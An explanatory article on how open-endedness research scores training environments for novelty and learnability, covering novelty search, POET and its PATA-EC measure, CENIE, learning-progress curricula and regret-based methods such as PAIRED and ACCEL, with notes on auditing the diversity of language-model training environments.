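# Novelty and Learnability Measures from Open-Endedness Research

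## Background: training environments and the search for endless new ones

Open-endedness research studies processes that keep producing new and different things without settling on a final answer. Biological evolution is the standard example. In machine learning, the aim is usually a program that keeps inventing problems for a learning system to practise on, so that the system keeps gaining skills after it has mastered the problems its designers thought of. Such a program can generate far more problems than anyone could use, so it needs a score to pick out the useful ones. Researchers first built these scores for simulated robots and simple games. Developers now train language models on large collections of software environments, and the same scores might help check how varied that training is.

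### Reinforcement learning, environments and tasks

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, meaning a program that observes and acts, receives a number called the reward for what it does, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent achieves its aim. The return is a weighted sum of the rewards, usually written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

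An environment is the simulated or software setting in which an agent acts. It determines which actions the agent can take, how each action changes the situation, what the agent sees, and when it receives reward. A task is a goal the agent is rewarded for achieving in that environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give some examples for language models. A folder of program code with a bug in it is an environment, and the task is to fix the bug. A grader, the program that scores the attempt, runs the code's tests and checks that they pass. A working copy of the Airbnb website is another environment, where a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. A simulated spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one. People in the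 industry also use "environment" loosely, so "a thousand environments" could mean a thousand different programs or a thousand bugs.

A task is useful for training only if some attempts at it go better than others. For example, in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm calculates a weight for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training moves the model towards what the successful attempts did. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing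 from the task.

The training curriculum is the set of environments and tasks an agent trains on, together with their order and how often each appears. Building one by hand is expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. So developers have begun to automate the work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's September report on its model of that name, describes a final training stage that added no new algorithms to the company's established recipe. DeepSeek made every substantive change in the data, using automated pipelines that construct environments and a growing supply of tasks for reinforcement learning. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes one such pipeline. It starts from records of agents using real tools,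 builds a graph of which tools go together, and walks along the graph to compose tasks that span several environments, with longer walks producing harder tasks.

Training on more environments seems to help. The pipeline in *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. Training on only 10 environments made the agent much worse on benchmarks, probably because it overfit to them. Training on 100 brought substantial gains, and 526 brought more. But each added environment also added some variety, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the number of environments and how much from their variety, or whether adding many near-copies would help.

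### From artificial life to generated environments

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the word "open-ended" in discussions of intelligent machines to a 1969 text by an author named Reader. Reader argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks, so comparing a machine with them task by task would never finish.

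Open-endedness research grew out of artificial life, a field that builds simulated worlds in which digital creatures evolve. In Tierra, a system that Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for the resources of a virtual computer. Parasites evolved, and then programs immune to the parasites. After a while, Tierra and systems like it struggled to produce anything new. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced a set of measurements called activity statistics, an early formal test of how open-ended such a world was, and a later world called Geb passed at the highest level. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, recall that this satisfied nobody, because anyone watching Geb could see creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster, and not much else. The test had passed a system that fell far short of what researchers hoped for, and any later measure could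 have the same flaw.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took a more direct route. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each by how near it comes to an objective, and breeds from the best. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) they dropped the objective and bred from whichever candidates behaved most differently from earlier ones. They called this novelty search. Their fuller account, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), defines the novelty of a candidate x as its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

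ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. A candidate scores higher when its region is less crowded. The formula does not define "dist", so the researcher has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley say this choice must fit the problem, just as an objective must.

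Stanley and Lehman tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. An algorithm that rewards nearness to the goal tends to get stuck in those dead ends, because the way out leads through places that score worse. Novelty search compared robots by where they ended up, so it kept exploring parts of the maze that no robot had reached. According to their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, it solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, against 3 of 40 for the search with an objective. The maze was designed to be deceptive, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary problems. On hundreds of random mazes, both methods failed more often as the mazes grew more complicated, though the failure rate rose much faster for the search with an objective.

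Stanley and Lehman argue more broadly in the book that the intermediate discoveries leading to an ambitious goal, which they call stepping stones, rarely resemble the goal. Early computers needed vacuum tubes, but the people who developed vacuum tubes were not thinking about computers. Microwave ovens came out of radar. Someone who funded only devices that looked a little more like a computer each year would have passed over the vacuum tube. If this is right, nobody can list in advance the training problems that lead to a very capable agent, and it makes more sense to collect many different ones and see where they lead. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest goals, about one stepping stone away. They also picked their historical cases because the paths were surprising, so the cases show that stepping stones can look nothing like the goal but are weaker evidence of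 how often that happens.

Novelty search is also limited, because a robot has only so many interesting ways to walk and a maze has only so many places to go. Stanley and colleagues argue that for the process to continue, it must produce new problems as well as new solutions. In their example, trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and once trees existed, giraffes could survive by eating the high leaves.

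In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes to reach general AI through "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn everything an intelligent system needs, whereas most researchers design the pieces by hand. The plan has three parts: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training environments. Clune considers the third the hardest and least studied. The learner needs the right environments in the right order, and that order depends on what it can already do. Having agents play against each other in a fixed world does not solve this problem, since an agent trained only on virtual Go will not learn to drive or write poetry. Scoring each environment by how much general intelligence it produces does not help either. It would require a definition of intelligence, and the score would stay flat for most of the process, just as an IQ test could not guide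 the breeding of cleverer bacteria.

Clune's main evidence that generating environments can work is that evolution did it once, but evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and Clune leaves open whether it could be done with less. Unlike the newborn learner Clune had in mind, today's language-model agents have already had extensive training when reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek first trained its model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The question Clune calls key still applies to both kinds of learner, namely what a program that generates environments should try to maximise. Clune had just worked on a first attempt at an answer, the system in Wang, Lehman and colleagues' *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which generates obstacle courses for a walking robot.

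### Four properties and a running example

There are endless possible environments, and most are useless. Some are so easy that every attempt succeeds, and others are impossible, perhaps because of a bug. A great many are repeats, since a program can endlessly change the numbers in one exercise. Even pipelines designed to avoid waste discard a lot. In the *Envs-FORGE* (2026) experiments, four methods of generating environments each produced between 194 and 210 task folders to get 100 verified environments, and verification does not check whether any of those 100 are nearly the same.

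Consider four candidates for an agent's training:

- **The coding task.** The code of an online shop works out discounts wrongly, and the agent must fix it so that the tests pass. At present it succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10.
- **The renumbered copy.** The code and the bug are the same, but the prices and the discount rate are different.
- **The unsolvable task.** Two tests demand different totals for the same order, so no change to the code can pass both.
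- **The web-shopping task.** On a simulated rental site, the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

Novelty is how much a new environment differs from those in the archive, measured either by a stated distance or by how poorly an observer predicts it. If the archive already contains the coding task, the copy should score close to zero and the web-shopping task should score high, but the unsolvable task may score high too. The score also depends on which distance is used. Comparing the files character by character would show many differences between the coding task and its copy, while comparing the steps needed to solve them would show almost none.

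Learnability is how much an agent, or in some formal definitions an observer, can still improve on an item from the agent's or observer's current level. An unsolvable task has no learnability for the agent. A copy of a task has about as much as the original, so selecting tasks by the agent's learnability alone would accept both.

A task is interesting if people, or a model that imitates them, judge it to be worth learning as well as new. Most people would dismiss a copy of an existing task even if it scored as new on some distance measure. A system called OMNI uses a language model to make this kind of judgement.

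Breadth is how much of a specified space of tasks or skills a whole curriculum covers. The coding task and the web-shopping task together cover more of that space than the coding task and its copy, and a thousand copies add almost nothing.

### Choosing the next task and auditing a finished set

Most of these scores exist to help a program choose what an agent should train on next. An audit instead measures how varied a finished curriculum was, and a score that is good for choosing tasks can be misleading in an audit.

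Learnability for the agent shows this most clearly. Suppose the agent ends training able to fix the discount bug every time. It has nothing left to learn from the coding task, so scoring the curriculum against the finished agent would give the most useful tasks zero. Scoring each task against the agent as it was when it trained on that task avoids this problem, but then two curricula that trained different agents are no longer measured against the same standard.

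Novelty similarly depends on order. Whichever of the coding task and its copy enters the archive second looks redundant. This is fine for a program choosing the next task, because either one will do, but an auditor wants a description of the set that doesn't change when the tasks are reordered.

Novelty checks can also be circular. If a developer admits only environments that exceed some novelty threshold, all of them will pass a later audit that uses the same distance measure and threshold. If that measure is poor, like the character-by-character comparison, a thousand renumbered copies could pass both the filter and the audit. An auditor therefore needs some evidence that the developer did not use to select the environments, such as a different distance measure or results from agents that were not used in the selection.

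Li and colleagues find that developers have well-established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but that there is still little research on measuring how diverse environments are.

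## Novelty: how POET tells one environment from another

POET trains simulated two-legged robots on obstacle courses and generates new courses during training. Each course is an environment with its own agent, a small neural network that receives 24 numbers about the robot's body and the ground ahead and controls four motors in the hips and knees. On every course, the robot earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

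### The loop and its novelty score

A run starts with one flat course and an untrained agent. POET then cycles through five steps, some more often than others:

1. It makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones, for instance by widening the gaps. Only a course whose agent already scores at least 200 can be a parent. Each child course starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
2. It runs the copied agent on the child and discards the child if the agent scores below 50 or above 300. This filter is the minimal criterion, which keeps out courses that are too hard or too easy for the present agents.
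3. It ranks the remaining children by novelty and admits them from the top until it reaches a limit. Before admitting a child, it tries the other agents on it, gives the child the best one, and checks the minimal criterion again. If the population is now too large (the limit was 20 courses in the main experiments), the oldest courses retire to the archive.
4. It trains every agent on its own course. The training method, an evolution strategy, makes 512 slightly altered copies of the network, scores each one, and shifts the network towards the copies that did best.
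5. At intervals, it tries each agent on the other courses, both as it stands and after one training step there. If a visiting agent outscores the course's own agent, a copy of the visitor replaces it. This is called transfer.

The original paper is not quite consistent about the third step. In one passage, POET admits the lowest-scoring children first when too many pass the filter, but the pseudocode ranks them by novelty. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), which extends the system, also describes a ranking by novelty.

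POET uses the novelty score from novelty search but applies it to courses instead of robot behaviour. A course's score is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the population and the archive, with k = 5 in both versions of POET. The distance between two courses is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their encodings, the lists of numbers from which the simulator builds them. Because the archive is included, a course that repeats a retired one gets a low score.

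Because POET averages the distances to five neighbours, a near-copy of an earlier course can score as very novel. Suppose a new course is at a distance of 0.1 from one earlier course, but that earlier course was itself unusual, so the next four neighbours are all at a distance of 3. The average is then 2.42. The score only drops once there are several copies. This probably does POET little harm, but anyone using the score to look for duplicates should also check the distance to the nearest neighbour.

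### What POET solved that simpler training could not

Are the courses POET invents actually hard? To find out, Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents directly on each, using the same evolution strategy. They made five attempts per course, each up to 16,000 training steps long. The best scores were:

| Course | Best score from direct training |
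|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Staircase with very large steps | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

POET's agents scored above 230 on all five. The directly trained agents could in principle have learned to cross dangerous obstacles, but they typically learned to walk up to one and stand still, because this avoids the 100-point penalty for falling.

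All five courses came from those POET had already solved, so the experiment shows that POET can solve courses that direct training cannot. It doesn't show that POET could solve a course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee this.

The POET paper also tested a stronger baseline, a curriculum that moved directly toward a target course. It sorted POET's courses by difficulty using three conditions: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6, and a roughness of at least 4.5. A course that meets one condition is "challenging", two make it "very challenging", and three make it "extremely challenging". For each of 18 target courses, an agent started on flat ground. Whenever it scored well enough, each obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one step closer to the target. The agent got as many training steps as POET had spent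 on the sequence of courses leading to that target, and each target had five attempts. This curriculum often solved the challenging courses but failed on the two harder levels. The harder the target, the further from it the agents ended up.

Transfer seems to explain much of the difference. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer switched off, it solved no extremely challenging courses. In one case where transfer helped, an agent had learned to shuffle along flat ground half-kneeling. The child of its course had small stumps, and a copy of the agent kept stumbling over them until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the original kneeling agent after the same amount of training.

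In the original experiments, POET tried to replace a course's agent roughly 19,000 times per run, and about half of the attempts succeeded. Many probably succeeded by luck. In *Enhanced POET*, an agent from another course had to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after the trial training step. The success rate fell to about 22%, and POET reached the same levels of difficulty and diversity with about 80% of the computation.

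None of these experiments switched off the novelty ranking. They show that training on many courses at once and moving agents between them helped, but they don't rule out that POET would have done nearly as well by admitting children at random from those that passed the filter.

### The trouble with hand-picked terrain numbers

The original encoding described stump height, gap width, step height, the number of steps and the roughness of the ground, all features that researchers chose by hand. POET used these numbers both as the environment encoding, which specifies what the simulator builds, and as the environment characterisation, which is used to measure how far apart two environments are.

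A characterisation like this only counts differences that somebody foresaw. If the simulator could also build low ceilings but ceiling height wasn't on the list, two courses that differed only in ceiling height would count as identical. The list is also useless outside its domain, since gap width doesn't apply to a car-racing game or a software environment.

Even for features on the list, distance can be a misleading measure of novelty. Widening a gap by 0.4 adds the same distance whether the gap was narrow enough for every robot to step over or already as wide as any robot can jump. In the first case the robot doesn't have to do anything new, and in the second the course may become impossible.

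The problem became pressing when Wang and colleagues wanted more varied terrain. *Enhanced POET* replaced the list of obstacles with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes can add nodes and connections to this network, so in theory it can produce any landscape at any level of detail. But a CPPN doesn't provide a short list of features to compare, and two networks with different wiring can produce nearly the same hill.

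### PATA-EC: comparing environments by how they rank agents

They decided to compare environments by how agents perform on them instead of by descriptions of the terrain. They reasoned that a new kind of challenge should change how the agents rank. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and ranks last on flat ground, but it ranks first on a course with high stumps, where the raised leg is useful. The change in ranking shows that the stumps pose a different challenge, without anyone having to define a stump for the system.

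Wang and colleagues call the resulting description PATA-EC, for Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterisation. To calculate it for an environment:

1. Run every agent on the environment, including the archived ones, and record the scores.
2. Clip the scores, so that anything below a lower bound counts as the lower bound and anything above an upper bound counts as the upper bound. If one robot falls at once and another falls two steps later, the difference says nothing useful about the course. The same goes for two robots that both find it trivially easy.
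3. Replace the scores with ranks.
4. Rescale the ranks so that they run evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.

The result is a list of numbers, one per agent, and the distance between two environments is the Euclidean distance between their lists. In preliminary tests, this worked better than distances based on rank correlation. POET uses these distances in the same nearest-neighbour formula as before.

With five agents, the rescaled ranks are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The scores below are made up, and agent E is the robot with the raised leg.

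| Course | Scores of A, B, C, D, E | Rescaled ranks | Distance from the flat course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 290, 270, 240, 200, 120 | 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly rough | 250, 230, 190, 150, 80 | 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5 | 0 |
| Small gaps | 210, 240, 180, 130, 70 | 0.25, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.5 | 0.35 |
| High stumps | 60, 90, 130, 190, 250 | −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 1.58 |

The high stumps reverse the agents' order. The five ranks change by 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The squares of these changes add up to 2.5, so the distance is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.58, which is the largest possible with five agents. With the small gaps, only A and B swap places. Their ranks change by 0.25 each, so the distance is the square root of 0.125, or about 0.35. The slightly rough course lowers every score but doesn't change the order, so its distance is 0. An overall change in difficulty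 affects the PATA-EC distance only if it changes how the agents rank against each other.

PATA-EC can also miss real differences between environments. If agent A is better than B at everything, and B is better than C at everything, then they rank A, B, C in every environment, even if the environments require different skills. This would happen with five snapshots of one agent that had steadily improved at everything. The method needs agents with different strengths, which POET tends to supply because it trains specialists. When Wang and colleagues tested agents from one run on its first 80 courses, none could handle most of them.

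The first impossible environment can also look fairly novel. If every agent fails outright, clipping makes all their scores equal. If tied agents share the average rank, every entry in the list is 0, and this list is about 0.79 away from any ordering of five agents without ties. POET therefore relies on the minimal criterion to reject the environment before the ranking.

The distances also depend on the size of the group. With 100 agents, reversing the whole ranking gives a distance of about 5.8, and swapping two neighbours gives about 0.014. The group grows during a POET run, so the same distance means different things early and late in the run. Before POET can compare older environments, it must also score the newer agents on them.

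### How well PATA-EC worked

Wang and colleagues first tried PATA-EC on the original terrain, where they could compare it with the hand-made measure. POET reached the same diversity and the same levels of difficulty with either measure, but it needed 82.4% more computation with PATA-EC (±7.31 percentage points). They counted computation in training steps, so the figure mostly reflects how much longer the search had to run. It may leave out some of the computation needed to run archived agents on new courses. For courses already in the population, many of the scores require no extra runs, since POET already tries agents on each other's courses for transfer.

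The hand-made measure was designed for this terrain, so matching it is a good result for PATA-EC, which contains no information about terrain. But the researchers judged success by the old categories of stumps, gaps and roughness, so the test could not show whether PATA-EC detects useful differences that the hand-made measure misses.

Enhanced POET had no hand-made measure to compare PATA-EC with on the CPPN terrain. It includes pictures of 12 courses from one run, which vary a great deal in overall shape and fine detail. These 12 were picked by repeatedly choosing the course furthest from those already chosen, as measured by PATA-EC. The pictures show that a large PATA-EC distance can go with a visible difference, but not how varied a typical sample of courses would be.

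Wang and colleagues also repeated their control experiments on the new terrain. From each of five runs they took one course that POET had solved early, one from the middle and one from late in the run, always choosing the one with the lowest initial score. They trained agents directly on these 15 courses, using the evolution strategy and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tried a curriculum that started with flat ground and raised the hills to full height in steps of 2%. Over 300 runs, these methods handled early courses but did much worse than POET on later ones, and direct training solved none of the late ones. Each control run had as much computation as POET had spent on the target course, on its ancestors and on transfer attempts into them. That total excludes the training of other agents in the population, some of which may have supplied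 useful skills, so the comparison somewhat favours POET.

### Different descriptions, same task

PATA-EC compares environments by how agents perform in them rather than by the parameters that describe them. A difference in performance is closer to a difference in what an agent has to learn, though the two are not the same.

POET's robots sense the ground with a rangefinder and cannot see colour, so painting a course red would leave every score the same, and the PATA-EC distance between the two versions would be 0. A measure that compared pictures of the courses might rate them as very different. Agents that do see colour may also cope well with the change. In *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, agents faced several kinds of unexpected change and adapted best to the "new object", which was an existing object in a different colour. The new colour had little effect on what the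 agents did.

Renaming actions is less harmless. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a way to change only the names of a language-model agent's actions, so the task keeps the same goals, rewards and action effects. The prompt introduces the new names, and using the old ones returns an error.

Some agents fail it anyway. *WebShop* is a simulated shopping site where an agent acts through two commands, "search" and "click". *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports that renaming them "find" and "press" cut the average reward of AgentLM-7B, an agent trained to imitate recorded examples, from 78.9 to 5.5. After further training to behave consistently under different names, it scored 76.0 with the new names. In a similar test, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that a model trained on examples tended to keep calling the old tools, while one trained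 by reinforcement learning sometimes switched to the new ones.

Renaming a task's commands can change how a group of agents ranks on it. Suppose agent A has memorised the command names and ranks first of five on the original task. On the renamed task it ranks last, and the other four each move up one place. The PATA-EC distance between the two tasks is about 1.12, against a maximum of 1.58, so the renamed copy looks like a very different environment. Without A in the group, the distance would be 0.

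The renamed task does give A something to learn, which is to read the list of commands. Li and colleagues warn that agents trained on environments that are too alike may overfit to surface patterns, and a few renamed copies could help prevent this. But a thousand copies would still teach only shopping. PATA-EC always measures distance relative to a particular group of agents, so whether the renamed task counts as novel depends on that group, and one member's quirks can account for part of the distance.

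### What later researchers did with these measures

*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) extends POET's loop to two-dimensional games modelled on *Zelda* and *Solar Fox*. Its system, PINSKY, generates levels along with agents to play them. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022) clusters PINSKY's levels to study whether agents mostly transfer to levels like their own or to unfamiliar ones. In the *Enhanced POET* run that Wang and colleagues illustrated, most successful transfers were between similar courses, but a few agents moved to very different ones.

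Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, kept PATA-EC unchanged but let the agents' neural networks grow during the run. Each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 hours of processor time, which limited them to two runs per method. The amount of computation required may be one reason nobody in this line of work tested the novelty score more thoroughly.

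Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, criticise both of POET's measures. They object that the terrain numbers are tied to one domain, and that the same settings can produce many different courses. PATA-EC needs a population of trained agents, which takes a lot of compute. It also doesn't measure whether an environment puts an agent in situations it has rarely met.

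Their alternative, CENIE, needs only one agent. It keeps a record of the agent's recent experience as pairs of states and actions, meaning the situations the agent was in and what it did there. It then fits a smooth probability distribution p to this record. To score a new environment, it runs the agent there, collects a new set of n pairs x₁ to xₙ, and calculates

novelty = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

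The score is high when the agent sees and does things that were rare in its recent training. Teoh and colleagues added it to two existing methods that choose environments by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. They tested the trained agents on six courses with a version of POET's walking robot. Adding novelty improved the results of ACCEL, the better of the two methods, on five courses and left them level on the sixth.

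They also compared results with and without novelty, a test missing from the POET papers. In a car-racing game, they used a version of Prioritized Level Replay to choose training tracks, then tested the agents on 20 tracks they had never seen. The average return was 392 when training tracks were chosen by regret alone, 465 by novelty alone, and 553 by both. With the walking robot, novelty alone did about as well as regret alone for this method, but worse than regret alone for ACCEL. So novelty does seem to help when added to regret, but its value as the only criterion depends on the domain and the method.

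CENIE can also misjudge novelty. If a robot freezes at the first obstacle, its record will look familiar whatever lies beyond it. If the states include colours, a recoloured environment could score as novel even though the agent has nothing new to do.

Developers of language-model agents often compare environments by the meaning of their text. *SPADE* (2026), a system in which one model designs environments and another trains on them, tracks diversity by semantic similarity. This measure detects a collapse in diversity. It was 0.70 in a version without a trained designer or a memory of earlier environments, but fell to 0.04 without the corpus that the system draws on.

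Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, compared three ways of measuring difference between environments, using 200 visual puzzles and games. For the first two, they used a language model to turn each environment's description or program code into a list of numbers, then picked 30 environments whose lists were far apart. For the third, they recorded 40 attempts at each environment, had GPT-5 break these down into abilities, such as "identifying the target position", and picked 30 environments that together required all the core abilities. They trained the same model on each set and tested it on 30 other environments. The set chosen by description improved on the untrained model by 2.8%, the set chosen by code by 19.5%, and the set chosen by abilities by 40.3%. A random 30 improved on it by 2.2%, and all 170 available environments by 7.5% with the same total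 amount of training. The *Agent World Model* experiment could not separate the number of environments from their variety, but in this one the 30 environments chosen by code or by abilities led to more improvement than all 170.

Most of the ability-based method's advantage may come from avoiding conflict between environments rather than from a better measure of difference. Besides measuring what agents must do, the method penalized pairs of environments whose training pushed the model's weights in opposite directions. The other two methods, which chose environments by description and by code, had no such penalty. Without it, the ability-based method's gain fell to 2.8%, the same as choosing by description and well below choosing by code.

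## Learnability: success bands, learning progress and regret

An agent may learn nothing from a new environment, either because the environment is impossible or because the agent has already mastered it. Nobody can observe in advance how much an agent will improve, so every measure of learnability uses a proxy: the agent's current score, the recent change in its success rate, its distance from the best achievable score, or how much its results vary across attempts.

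### The minimal criterion

Wang and colleagues developed POET's minimal criterion, a score between 50 and 300, from an earlier algorithm called minimal criterion coevolution, which evolved mazes together with programs that solve them. The earlier algorithm kept a maze only if some current program could solve it, so it rejected mazes that a program could have learned to solve with a little training. POET counts a course as solved at 230, so the lower limit of 50 admits courses that no agent can solve yet. The upper limit of 300 also admits some courses that the agent already solves but could cross more efficiently.

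The score mostly reflects how far the robot gets, not how much it can learn. A robot that walks half the course and stops at a gap too wide for any robot could score well over 50, so POET might admit a course that no robot can finish. A robot that trips over the first stump scores below 50, and POET rejects the course even if the robot would have learned to clear the stump after a few training steps. The lower limit does catch some hopeless cases, since the directly trained robots that learned to stand still in front of obstacles never scored above 39.6.

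The limits of 50 and 300 also only make sense for this robot and this reward, as *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) points out. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the equivalent is a band of success rates, such as 20% to 80%. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Minecraft of how such a band can mislead. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, even an agent that has learned the task perfectly will succeed only 20% of the time. The band would keep selecting the task, although the agent has nothing left to learn.

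### Learning progress

Kanitscheider and colleagues instead measured learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. When the success rate for jungle planks settles at 20%, learning progress on that task falls to zero.

It is difficult to measure this change well, because a success rate from a limited number of attempts is noisy. Suppose we make n attempts at each of two moments, Δt apart, and divide the difference in success rate by Δt. The expected squared error is roughly

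2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

where σ² is the variance of a single attempt and μ″ is how sharply the true success curve bends. Waiting longer between measurements reduces the error from noise but increases the error from missing a recent bend in the curve. Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore used two moving averages, which draw on all the earlier measurements.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, adapted the method. For each task, their version works like this:

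1. Test the agent at regular intervals and record its success rate, s.
2. Correct for luck by calculating (s − r)/(1 − r), where r is the success rate of an agent that acts at random.
3. Update a fast average, p_fast, by taking 10% of the new corrected rate and 90% of the old average.
4. Update a slow average, p_slow, by taking 10% of the new p_fast and 90% of the old p_slow.
5. Put both averages through the function f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).
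6. Calculate learning progress as |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|.

The agent then trains mostly on the tasks with the highest learning progress.

The function f gives more weight to improvements on tasks the agent rarely completes. A rise in success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes a difference of 0.19, but one from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes only 0.02. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted their agent to learn many tasks more than to perfect the ones it could already do. But f also gives less weight to improvements on tasks that a random agent often completes by chance, because their success rates are high before the agent has learned anything. Zhang and colleagues added the correction in step 2 to address this. In a test on Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the agent learned more tasks with the correction than without it.

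Taking the absolute difference also counts falling success rates, which brings back tasks the agent is starting to forget. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements, their agent went through cycles of forgetting. For example, if it got better at collecting saplings, it spent more time above ground, improved at other surface tasks and was given more of them, while forgetting how to mine.

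Their main experiment asked an agent to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request, and counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time. When items were chosen uniformly at random, the agent learned 17. Adding a bonus for collecting any item on the list raised this to 43, and removing the bonus for items the agent could already obtain raised it to about 70. Choosing items by learning progress as well raised it to 82. The curriculum helped, but most of the improvement came from the bonuses. Each method had only one full run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. The researchers say, however, that they found little variation between runs.

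If an agent never succeeds at a task, its learning progress is zero, whether the task is impossible or requires just one more skill. The bonuses helped produce the first successes by giving the agent a reason to try things it had never done. Learning progress also needs a history of results for each task, which a newly generated task doesn't have, and regular testing takes a lot of compute when there are many tasks.

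Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid the need for a history. They run the agent in a new environment, calculate one trial training step, and measure how far it would move the network's weights. If the step follows the slope of the expected return, the improvement in that environment is approximately

(1/α) · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where θ stands for the weights and α for the size of the training step. On unfamiliar grid mazes, agents trained this way had a normalised score of 0.964, against 0.808 for the best competing method. (The score is the mean of the middle half of the results.) Yuan and colleagues present the formula as a motivation, since real training steps only approximate the slope. A lucky result can also move the weights a long way, so a large step doesn't always mean that the agent has learned something.

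### Regret

Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. It is zero in an environment the agent has mastered and in an impossible one, where no agent could do better. In other environments, it measures how much the agent could improve, and it doesn't require hand-picked limits.

The difficulty is that the best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated it with a second agent. Their system, PAIRED, has a protagonist, which is the agent they want to train, an antagonist, and a program that builds environments. Both agents make several attempts in each environment, and

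estimated regret = the antagonist's best return − the protagonist's average return.

The builder and the antagonist learn to increase this number, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. The builder gains nothing from an impossible maze, since both agents fail, so it has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If the three reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the protagonist's largest regret across all environments is as small as possible.

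In practice, PAIRED is difficult to train, so later methods estimate regret from one agent's own experience. They use the agent's value function, which predicts the return it will get from its current situation:

- *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) uses the size of the gap between actual and predicted returns, whether the result was better or worse than predicted.
- *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) has two versions. One counts only results that were better than predicted, and the other subtracts the prediction from the highest return the agent has ever had in that environment.
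- ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, counts only results that were better than predicted, and makes small changes to high-scoring environments to produce new ones. On the walking robot's terrain, it reached about the same complexity as POET with less than 0.05% of the simulated experience, and it trained a single general agent on one graphics processor.

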